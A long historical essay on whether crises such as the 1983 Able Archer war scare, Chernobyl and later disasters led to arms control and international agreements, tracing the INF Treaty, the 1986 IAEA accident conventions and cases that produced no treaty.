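The first American cruise missiles reached Britain in mid-November. On 20 November the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet nuclear weapons destroy Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it, when a movement to freeze nuclear arsenals already had wide support. Two days later the West German parliament voted to accept the Pershing IIs, and on 23 November the Soviet delegation left the INF talks. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that the last meeting was the shortest of the negotiations, and that when Nitze invited Kvitsinsky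 to make an opening statement, Kvitsinsky read out his closing remarks.

The other talks soon stopped too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* records that the negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons held their last session on 8 December, and those on conventional forces in Europe a week later, with no date set for resuming either. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had threatened on 26 October to leave the INF talks if the deployment went ahead, so the walkout cannot have been a reaction to Able Archer. But two months of alarm had not made either government more willing to compromise on the missiles. In a statement on the day of the walkout, Reagan offered to resume talks at once but defended the deployment that had caused the breakdown (Reagan Library, 1983).

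### Did Able Archer nearly start a war?

Able Archer attracted no public attention at the time. The claim that it nearly caused a war first appeared in print in 1988. It came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had secretly worked for the British. He recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow had sent its foreign stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. In his account, the KGB feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. He linked this fear to RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear strike.

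American intelligence supplied separate evidence. On 5 November Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to leave within thirty minutes. Perroots advised his commander to keep watching but not to raise the American alert level. A report in December added that a Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In a January 1989 memorandum, which the Office of the Historian published in 2021, Perroots wrote that he did not know what he would have advised had he known this. He also noted that Gordievsky had been unaware of the air force alert, so the two accounts are independent.

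The memorandum led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, to review the episode. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The staff listed Soviet measures that American intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. These included moving nuclear weapons to their delivery units by helicopter and suspending nearly all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. The board concluded in February 1990 that some Soviet forces had apparently been preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike.

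The board also criticised two 1984 intelligence estimates that confidently dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. It thought analysts had explained away facts that did not fit and should have given Reagan more than one interpretation. But the board was more cautious in its own conclusion than many later retellings. It found the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge" and acknowledged that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war.

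The government released the review in October 2015, after a twelve-year effort by the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for declassification. National Security Archive (2025) adds a Soviet General Staff analysis from February 1984, whose author complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. The group also reports that the State Department has since removed the Perroots memorandum and the rest of a fifteen-page appendix from its official history.

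Miles thinks the near miss is a myth. He argues that people who believe in it rely on Gordievsky and on American documents, which can show what Americans believed about Soviet fears but not what Soviet leaders feared. He instead used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and interviews with its officials. East German officers knew Able Archer's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about the exercise. A well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers believed they would recognise a real order to release nuclear weapons because they were listening to the communications system that would carry it.

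RYaN looks much less alarming in these files than in Gordievsky's account. In 1983 it was a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. Its staff were still arguing over which signs of war to track, such as full car parks at government buildings or the mass slaughter of livestock. They did not settle on a final list of 292 signs until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about the project had yet to be made.

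The Soviet leadership's behaviour also supports Miles. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down. Its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. At the next one, on 24 November, it decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. The shootdown, which the whole world knew about, thus led to a small but definite act of restraint within three months, while there is no record that the Politburo discussed Able Archer.

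Miles cites the Petrov incident as further evidence that Soviet commanders did not expect an American attack, since if they had, they would hardly have dismissed a warning from their own satellites so quickly. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that the incident may be a better test of how stable the nuclear balance was than Able Archer, which resembled exercises Soviet officers had seen every year. It is also a less comforting test, because the outcome depended partly on one officer's judgement during a few minutes.

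Miles says the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, and argues that a frightened command would have kept the alert in place. The American review board put the end of the alert at about 11 November. If the board is right, this argument fails, although the rest of his case does not depend on it. His sources are also limited, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and retired generals have reasons to deny that they ever panicked.

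Some Soviet air units went on an unusual alert in November 1983. Miles accepts that individual military districts also took precautions, though he regards these precautions as ordinary signalling during a large NATO exercise. Soviet leaders were seriously worried about the general direction of events. In June Andropov had told Averell Harriman, who negotiated the test ban twenty years earlier, that war might come through miscalculation. But the available evidence doesn't support the claim that Soviet leaders expected an attack in November or considered striking first. The danger lay mostly in what might have followed if Perroots had recommended an American alert and Soviet commanders had responded to it.

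### What the scare did to Reagan

A mistaken belief in a near miss can still influence a leader. Torigian notes that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare could affect his policy whether or not Moscow was really afraid. He compares this with Khrushchev's mistaken belief that Soviet nuclear threats had settled the Suez crisis of 1956.

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* on 10 October, and his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day records that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. On 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no intention of attacking, though without being soft on them. That day he also attended a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he called "most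 sobering".

No document shows that Reagan wrote the November entry in response to Able Archer. The Office of the Historian found only one intelligence summary, dated 10 November, that might have told him or other senior policymakers about the Soviet alert, and could not establish what prompted his remark. On 16 November his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, wrote to him that analysts and other observers returning from the Soviet Union had uniformly reported a high level of anxiety there. Reagan may simply have been responding to these general reports, without knowing anything about armed aircraft in East Germany.

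The day after the diary entry, a small group of officials agreed that Reagan should give a speech clarifying his Soviet policy. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, began drafting it that month, and Reagan delivered it on 16 January 1984. Ten months after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he said that deterrence was only part of American policy and called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals and regular high-level meetings. The Soviet news agency dismissed the speech as propaganda.

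*The Reagan Reversal* (Fischer, 1997) treats this as the turning point because Reagan began to seek better relations fifteen months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, Fischer attributes the change to Reagan's growing awareness that a confrontation could get out of control, and points to the airliner, the film and Able Archer.

McFarlane rejected this explanation. In 1988 he told a government interviewer that Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. He said Reagan saw the war talk as either a peculiar Soviet paranoia or an attempt at intimidation, and intended to ignore it either way. Some earlier evidence supports him. A policy directive from January 1983 already listed negotiation among the administration's aims, and Reagan met the Soviet ambassador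 privately that February. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* likewise presents Reagan as a strategist carrying out a plan.

But McFarlane was speaking five years later, and the diary contradicts part of his account. It shows that in November 1983 Reagan did think Soviet fear called for a response. Later he wondered in his diary whether "maybe they are scared of us", as the National Security Archive notes, and wanted to discuss it with the Soviets face to face. His view of the other side seems to have changed. He had assumed that Soviet leaders knew the United States would never attack first, and he now suspected that they did not. "Reversal" is probably too strong a word for this, because Reagan kept his military programmes and had already wanted talks of some kind.

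The public did not change in a similar way. *Before and after the day after* used telephone surveys of random samples of Americans, taken before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast, and also examined communications to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups. It found no transformation in views on defence or nuclear war and no new wave of anti-nuclear campaigning. To the researchers' surprise, the film slightly rallied people around Reagan. Nuclear war was more prominent in people's minds afterwards, even among those who had not watched, but this did not lead them to support a different policy. The administration also had its own interpretation ready. Reagan thought the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" as an argument for his existing course, and Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after it.

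The public learned of the Petrov incident and the alleged crisis over Able Archer only years later, so neither was a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Without public pressure, any effect of the scare depended on a few officials and a president willing to change his mind. For the same reason, opponents in Congress and the press had no particular event to explain away.

### Waiting for a partner

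The war scare may have made Reagan readier to negotiate, but he had no Soviet counterpart able to do so. Andropov was gravely ill throughout the autumn and died in February 1984, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also in poor health. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* interprets the walkout as a sign of paralysis in the Kremlin more than of aggression. The Soviet leaders had threatened to leave, so they had to do it or lose credibility, and afterwards they had no easy way to return.

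American officials did make some adjustments on their own. By the spring of 1984 some thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises. The talks on conventional forces restarted in March. In July the two governments agreed to upgrade the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, so that it could carry maps, charts and photographs by fax as well as text. Reagan had proposed this in May 1983, before the airliner was shot down and before Able Archer, so the idea did not come from the scare. Like the original link, the upgrade was cheap and limited neither side's weapons, which may be why it was possible in a year when the nuclear arms talks were suspended.

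The Soviets agreed to return to those talks when Shultz met their foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in January 1985. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American negotiator recalls that they agreed on the condition that the talks also cover space weapons. They feared that the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, would let the United States strike first and then stop whatever Soviet missiles survived. New negotiations opened in March, just after Chernenko died and Gorbachev replaced him. The Soviets had therefore decided to resume talks before Gorbachev took over, but the concessions that produced a treaty came after he did.

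Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985 and jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In a New Year message to the Soviet people, printed in the Los Angeles Times as *Text of Reagan's Speech to Soviets* (1986), Reagan said the meeting was meant to reduce suspicion and mistrust. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders came close to a sweeping agreement on nuclear arms, including the missiles in Europe. They failed to conclude it because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space-based missile defence to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

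By then the Chernobyl accident had strengthened Gorbachev's fear of nuclear war. In February 1987 he stopped making a deal on the European missiles conditional on limits on missile defence. Khrushchev had made a similar concession in July 1963, when he dropped his demand for a moratorium on underground tests. Over the months after February 1987, Gorbachev also agreed to eliminate Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Asia, and the two sides extended the ban to shorter-range missiles.

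In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The idea came from American senators, who had promoted it since the early 1980s. The centers routinely exchange notices of missile launches and other information required by treaties, while leaders use the hotline for crises. The centers were one of the few measures that dealt directly with the kind of misunderstanding people feared in 1983, but launch notices would not have covered the Able Archer exercise because it involved no missile launches.

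Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, and gave the two countries three years to destroy the ones they had. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, and it let each side remove and keep the warheads' nuclear devices. The missiles carried only a small share of the two arsenals, but for the first time the superpowers had abolished a class of nuclear weapon instead of limiting its growth.

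Verification had changed the most since 1963, when a dispute over inspections prevented a comprehensive test ban. Under the INF Treaty each side could make up to twenty short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and fewer for the next ten. Inspectors were also stationed permanently at the gates of one missile plant in each country. Alarm in Washington could not have secured these terms without Gorbachev, who accepted what earlier Soviet leaders had treated as spying.

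A rival explanation credits the treaty to NATO's missile deployment. *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that neither side had enough incentive to compromise while protests in Western Europe might still stop the deployment. Once the Pershing IIs were in place, the Soviet Union could get them removed only by giving up something in return. This explains the terms well, since Gorbachev accepted roughly what Brezhnev and Andropov had refused when they hoped to block the missiles without giving up anything. It explains the timing less well, because the first Pershing IIs arrived at the end of 1983 and Moscow offered no such exchange until after it had a new leader. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in a passage quoted by History News Network that Reagan's hard line had strengthened those in the Politburo who wanted to copy it.

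The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) puts more weight on who was in charge, and the order of events supports this. The scare probably helped make Reagan willing to take a Soviet offer seriously, but it did not produce the offer. If Chernenko had lived another five years, historians might well count 1983 among the crises that led to no arms control agreement.

The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988. It remained in force until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile that broke the range limit.

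## Chernobyl, the 1986 accident conventions and arms control

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is the usual example of a disaster that led quickly to international agreement. People who cite it often merge the claim that the accident produced new international law with the claim that it changed Mikhail Gorbachev's thinking about nuclear weapons and so helped to end the deadlock in arms control. The first claim is largely right, although the treaties required little of the countries that signed them. The second is harder to establish, because Gorbachev had publicly proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the accident.

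### From the explosion to the special session

The accident happened during a test of the fourth reactor's emergency power supply. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government inquiry, told the Politburo in July that the operators had switched off safety systems and that flaws in the reactor's design had made their mistakes much worse. His report is in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), a translation of the official working notes.

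The first reports to reach Moscow were badly wrong. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American documents, includes a Ministry of Energy report that firefighters had put out the fire, that crews were cooling the core and that nobody needed to leave the nearby city of Pripyat. Soviet leaders soon learned that the accident was far more serious and ordered an evacuation. At a Politburo session a few days after the explosion, the official in charge of energy said the situation was catastrophic and the reactor was practically destroyed.

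Moscow told foreign governments none of this. On 28 April, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away, detected abnormally high radiation. The Option Space recounts that the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after Swedish pressure. The announcement was a few sentences long, and according to The Cipher Brief, the Soviet news agency followed it with a list of nuclear mishaps in the United States.

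The fallout settled who was responsible, a question that can delay the response to other kinds of accident. Swedish scientists could tell from the particles that they came from a reactor and not a bomb test, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Soviet secrecy also made it obvious that no treaty obliged a government to warn other countries that a radioactive cloud was heading towards them.

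Both blocs asked for such a rule within three weeks of the accident. In early May the leaders of seven industrial countries, meeting in Tokyo, offered the Soviet Union help and called for wider international guidelines on sharing information about accidents. On 14 May Gorbachev spoke about the accident on television for the first time and proposed an international system of early warning. Both sides wanted to work through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body linked to the United Nations that promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

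The IAEA's governing board decided on 21 May to have two conventions drafted. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July under a Dutch chairman, with deputies from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany, and agreed on both texts by 15 August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that they reached consensus, though some had reservations about particular provisions. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

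### What the conventions require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries at risk. It must promptly pass on what it knows about the cause and time of the accident, the size and composition of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures it is taking. Each party must keep a contact point open around the clock.

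The convention covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which is broad enough to include reactors on submarines, but its list of facilities and activities leaves out nuclear weapons. Governments may report accidents with weapons, and the five nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. The text gives no radiation level above which a government must report an accident, so the government that had the accident makes the first judgement about whether it has to tell anyone. There is no penalty for staying silent, and a country can declare on joining that it will not accept arbitration or the International Court of Justice in a dispute.

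The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), creates no duty to help. A party that receives a request must only decide promptly whether it can assist and on what terms. Parties must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could lend. Most of the text deals with practical questions that could otherwise delay help. The country asking for help directs the operation on its own territory. It must normally protect foreign teams from arrest and prosecution, exempt them from taxes, and take over any claims for damage they cause, but a country can opt out of the rules on immunity and liability when it joins.

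Each convention needed the consent of only three countries to enter into force. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. Several governments had promised at the signing to apply the conventions provisionally until then, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions* (1986). The assistance convention later had 128 parties, four of them international organisations (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020).

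### What was ready before the accident

Negotiators could draft two treaties in under four weeks because much of the text already existed. The IAEA had worked on emergency help since 1959. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 review in the agency's bulletin, lists a 1963 agreement with four Nordic countries, model agreements the agency circulated in 1967, and several agreements between European neighbours from 1977 onwards.

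In 1982 the IAEA's board began work on a more general set of terms. Experts from 22 countries met in April 1983, and the agency published the result in January 1984 as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident*. The guidelines cover who directs the operation, contact points, confidential information, costs, liability, immunities and the settlement of disputes. The assistance convention covers the same subjects, often in similar words. One difference is that under the guidelines the country receiving help should pay for it unless the two sides agree otherwise, while under the convention helpers should consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear plants when deciding whether to charge.

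A second group of experts, which included Soviet and American members, met in May 1984 to discuss warnings. The IAEA published their recommendations in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The guidelines defined an accident as reportable if it might send radioactive material across a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The first article of the notification convention uses the same phrase, and the convention's list of information to exchange is nearly identical to the one in the guidelines. Soviet experts had helped write the guidelines that their government ignored fifteen months later, after the Chernobyl accident.

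The accident turned these proposals from advice into an obligation and widened the group of countries with a right to be warned. The 1985 guidelines were meant for neighbouring states, and the practical test for giving notice was whether a plant's emergency planning zone crossed the border. Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign country, so Sweden would not have received a warning under this test. Under the convention, distance does not matter if the release could affect another country.

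The guidelines also usefully recommended that neighbours exchange technical data about plants in advance, test their communication links often and rehearse joint emergency plans. The convention leaves such arrangements to any governments that want them. The negotiators made the least demanding part of the guidelines compulsory, which probably helps explain how they finished so quickly.

The Option Space credits the speed mainly to the IAEA. It argues that, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union might have avoided a conference called by Western governments, and those governments might have distrusted one called by Moscow. Both sides already belonged to the IAEA, which had technical experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. The alternatives were poor because a veto could block the UN Security Council, and the Soviet Union did not belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development,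 a group of mostly Western economies.

This is a convincing explanation of why the drafting took weeks instead of years. Governments also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. In the IAEA record of the special session, one delegate said that the accident had dealt nuclear energy a near-fatal blow and that the industry's future was at stake. The conventions let governments with nuclear programmes show that they had responded, without closing or rebuilding any reactors.

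### Why safety rules took until 1994

A warning system reduces the harm from an accident but does not prevent one. In August 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Post-Mortem* doubted whether the IAEA was ready or able to clamp down on countries whose nuclear programmes fell short of strict safety standards. The agency had published safety codes for years, but they were voluntary, and governments regarded the safety of their reactors as their own business.

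The July Politburo meeting shows how expensive and disruptive binding standards would have been for the Soviet Union, which used Chernobyl-type reactors in about 40 per cent of its nuclear plants. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev, 1986), kept by Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, records an energy official saying that the oldest units at several plants would have to close and that repairing others would take a year and be very expensive. Gorbachev had just told the nuclear industry's representatives that such reactors were dangerous and should be banned, but he dismissed the proposal to shut them down as "not serious". The inquiry recommended that the country start no new reactors of this type but finish the six already under construction.

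Plant operators acted before governments did. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants. They modelled it on an American industry body set up after the Three Mile Island accident.

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996. By 1994 the Soviet Union had broken up, and Western governments were worried about the ageing reactors in its successor states. The convention requires its parties to have safety laws and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. They must also review the safety of existing plants and shut down those they cannot upgrade, although they may consider their energy needs when deciding how soon. The convention covers only civilian power plants on land, and it does not make the IAEA's detailed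 technical standards legally binding. Parties write reports on their own performance and question one another about them at regular meetings. No international inspectors check the reports, and there are no penalties for non-compliance.

The IAEA had the same experts and members throughout these eight years, so its existence cannot by itself explain why the 1986 conventions succeeded. The conventions also had a nearly finished text and required very little of governments. In 1986, when alarm was greatest, the safety rules had no such text and would have required more. Even in 1994, governments accepted them only in a form that left most decisions to individual countries.

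### Did the accident change Gorbachev?

Gorbachev encouraged the belief that Chernobyl had changed him. In a 2006 essay he wrote that the accident had opened his eyes like nothing else, because he could now imagine much more clearly what a nuclear bomb would do. But he wrote this twenty years later, when he was known around the world for ending the Cold War. Records from 1986 are a better guide to how much his policy changed.

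In his television address on 14 May, Gorbachev presented Chernobyl as a small foretaste of nuclear war. He extended a Soviet halt to nuclear tests until 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited Reagan to meet him to agree on a test ban. The halt had begun in August 1985, well before the accident, but the accident may have saved it. In April 1986 the Soviet government had declared itself free to resume testing because the United States had continued its own programme.

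It also failed to produce a treaty. Reagan's government wanted to continue testing and refused to join the Soviet halt. Gorbachev extended the halt once more, to the end of 1986, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Gorbachev also used the speech's discussion of nuclear war to draw attention away from his eighteen days of public silence about the accident. Jack Matlock, Reagan's Soviet specialist, called Moscow's handling of Chernobyl a "PR fiasco". In a memo in the National Security Archive's Chernobyl collection, he also advised against exploiting it too openly, because this could annoy the European public and corner Gorbachev before further negotiations. Kennedy had similarly kept quiet about a suspected Soviet test in June 1963, before the Moscow talks.

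Gorbachev also connected Chernobyl with nuclear war in private, so the comparison was more than propaganda. At one Politburo session after the accident, he said that one or two more such accidents would do worse damage than a total nuclear war. At a meeting on 3 July, he called Chernobyl an event "close to the use of a weapon of mass destruction". His defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, had made the same comparison earlier in the meeting and added that the storage of Soviet nuclear warheads was not in good order.

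Yet Chernyaev's notes of the July meeting contain no proposal to change Soviet policy on weapons. The participants argued about reactor design, incompetent managers, the location of power stations and who deserved punishment. Gorbachev mainly demanded honesty. He asked why the first information about the radioactive cloud had come from the Swedes. He wanted the IAEA and the rest of the world to get a full account, and said concealment would only harm the Soviet Union. But at that stage he made an exception for anything "specifically military".

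Chernobyl may also have influenced arms control less directly. Gorbachev discovered in these weeks that the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran both the nuclear weapons industry and much of the civilian one, had long escaped outside scrutiny. He told its officials and scientists that they had expected the leadership to look up to them as gods. Having just learned how badly such experts could mislead him, he may have been readier to overrule the military on other subjects. No document from the July meeting shows him drawing that conclusion, so this is an inference from his anger.

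### Motives that came before Chernobyl

On 15 January 1986, Gorbachev had announced a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Its first stage would have halved the superpowers' long-range weapons and removed all medium-range missiles from Europe. Later stages would have brought in Britain, France and China, banned nuclear tests and eliminated the remaining weapons.

The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) traces the plan to the spring of 1985, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, ordered a small group to begin drafting it. The drafters thought the offer would make good propaganda and that the Americans would almost certainly refuse it. Gorbachev took it more seriously and approved it in December. Andrey Grachev, his spokesman and biographer, says Gorbachev thereby "trapped" his own military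 into supporting deep cuts.

Reagan liked Gorbachev's plan, but many of his officials did not. His reply in February took up only part of the first stage, the elimination of medium-range missiles. Gorbachev was impatient with the stalemate before the accident. On 4 April, three weeks before it, he complained to visiting members of Congress that Washington would not test his sincerity by accepting his proposals.

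Economic strain also pushed Gorbachev towards agreement. Soviet growth had been slowing for years while the military took a large share of national output, and the price of oil, a major source of foreign currency, fell by more than half in early 1986. The cost of the Chernobyl clean-up and the loss of electricity added to the strain, so the accident and the economy partly overlap as explanations. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok also describes a personal motive, Gorbachev's moral revulsion against nuclear weapons. He quotes Gorbachev's recollection that some reformist colleagues came to him in shock once they had to sign nuclear documents themselves.

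Other historians argue that the accident's largest political effects were inside the Soviet Union. In his 2018 history of the disaster, Serhii Plokhy stresses that anger at the cover-up strengthened the movement for Ukrainian independence. This effect came too late to explain the concessions Gorbachev made in 1986 and 1987.

### Stockholm and Reykjavik

The Soviet Union made the first of those concessions at a conference in Stockholm, where 35 countries from both blocs and neutral Europe had been discussing since January 1984 how to make military exercises less alarming. Western governments wanted the right to inspect exercises on the spot, which Moscow had long resisted. In August 1986 the Soviet delegation accepted inspections, and on the 29th Akhromeyev went to Stockholm to confirm the new position. That same day in Vienna, Soviet experts finished a week of meetings in which they explained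 the Chernobyl accident to the IAEA.

The conference completed its agreement on 19 September. Governments had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Able Archer 83 would not have required notice, because it involved too few troops. A participant that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, which the other country could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. The country had to admit inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The Soviet Union had never before accepted compulsory inspections of military activity on its own territory.

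Gorbachev had accepted the principle of on-site inspection before Chernobyl. He included it in his January plan and repeated it in a speech in East Berlin on 18 April, eight days before the explosion. The accident may still have helped him to overcome resistance at home. In the space of a few weeks, the Soviet government gave the IAEA a fairly candid account of the accident, agreed to report future accidents and opened its military exercises to foreign officers. The timing suggests a connection, but the public record of the Stockholm decision does not establish that Chernobyl helped him to secure it.

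The link is weaker still at Reykjavik, where Gorbachev and Reagan met in October. Gorbachev had asked for the meeting in a letter of 15 September because the formal talks were going nowhere. According to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), he told the officials preparing for it to aim to eliminate all nuclear weapons on the basis of the January plan, and to put long-range weapons ahead of nuclear testing. He had thus moved the test ban, which he had tied to Chernobyl in May, down his list of priorities. Notes of the same discussion record him warning that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

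After the summit failed over missile defence, Gorbachev and his foreign minister discussed a further concession with the Politburo on 30 October. It would allow some testing of defensive systems outside the laboratory, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton think this largely met Reagan's terms but came too late for the sweeping agreement the two leaders had discussed. The Iran–Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to damage Reagan's standing and force out some of his advisers, and the American military opposed giving up ballistic missiles. The narrower treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed in December 1987.

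## Crises that produced no agreement, and what separates them

Writers on arms control return to the Cuban missile crisis, the 1983 war scare and Chernobyl because treaties followed all three. Anyone who studies only such cases will find features they share, such as a proposal made beforehand, but cannot tell whether those features matter, because crises that produced no agreement may have had them too. Avoiding this selection bias means studying those crises as well. Agreements reached without a crisis are also useful, because they show that a crisis is not always necessary. Governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 although no disaster had happened in either place.

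The record of crises that produced no agreement will always be incomplete. Petrov's 1983 false alarm stayed secret for years, and other scares are probably still secret. A near-disaster that hardly anyone hears about is unlikely to produce a treaty, so the known cases probably make crises look more likely to lead to agreements than they are.

### Crises with little to show for them

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling, operators made the problem worse, and the core partly melted. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission called for better training and emergency planning, the federal regulator changed its rules, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own procedures, but no treaty followed. The accident had exposed faults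 that the United States could fix alone, and it had hurt nobody abroad.

Three Mile Island may still have helped later, because plant operators used the American institute as their model after Chernobyl. Whether it counts as a crisis without results therefore depends partly on how long after the accident one looks.

The accident at Fukushima in Japan, which began on 11 March 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami, has the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. The IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that September, almost as quickly as they had adopted the Chernobyl conventions, but the plan was voluntary. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require improvements at existing plants. The United States and others opposed this, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. Governments had the same agency as in 1986,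 a treaty already in force and a specific amendment to consider, but most of the fallout had blown over the Pacific, and few of them wanted new obligations for their own reactors.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off Norway on a path like that of a missile from an American submarine. The rocket carried instruments for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear strike, then saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts disagree about how dangerous those few minutes were. No treaty followed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre for sharing data on missile launches, but they never opened it.

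Covid-19 did far more harm than any nuclear accident. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that it caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths and points out that societies could buy effective protection against the next pandemic, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and filtering indoor air. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The World Health Organization's (WHO) governing assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding.

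The WHO Pandemic Agreement does not yet bind any country. *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (Ananthan, 2026) reported that governments agreed on the main text by setting aside its most contentious part, an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that come from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished. In September 2026, one of the agreement's architects warned against delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Two months later, governments again promised to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026). Even a finished treaty would have no means of enforcement, and the United States has stayed out.

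The size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to how governments will respond. The SARS outbreak of 2003 killed fewer than a thousand people, yet within two years governments had adopted a stronger version of the binding International Health Regulations, a revision they had been working on since 1995.

### Sputnik and the ozone hole

Some shocks prompt plenty of action, but that action increases competition. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, and the admiral in charge of American naval research dismissed it as a lump of iron that almost anyone could have launched. But the public saw that a country able to launch a satellite might also be able to deliver a nuclear warhead. Americans had not been much alarmed by news of the Soviet hydrogen bomb or of a long-range missile test that August, but Sputnik made them take both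 seriously.

Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into schools and universities. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had tripled. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had proposed such a foundation in 1945, twelve years before Sputnik, with a first budget of $33.5 million. Congress eventually created it but gave it only $3.5 million in its first full year.

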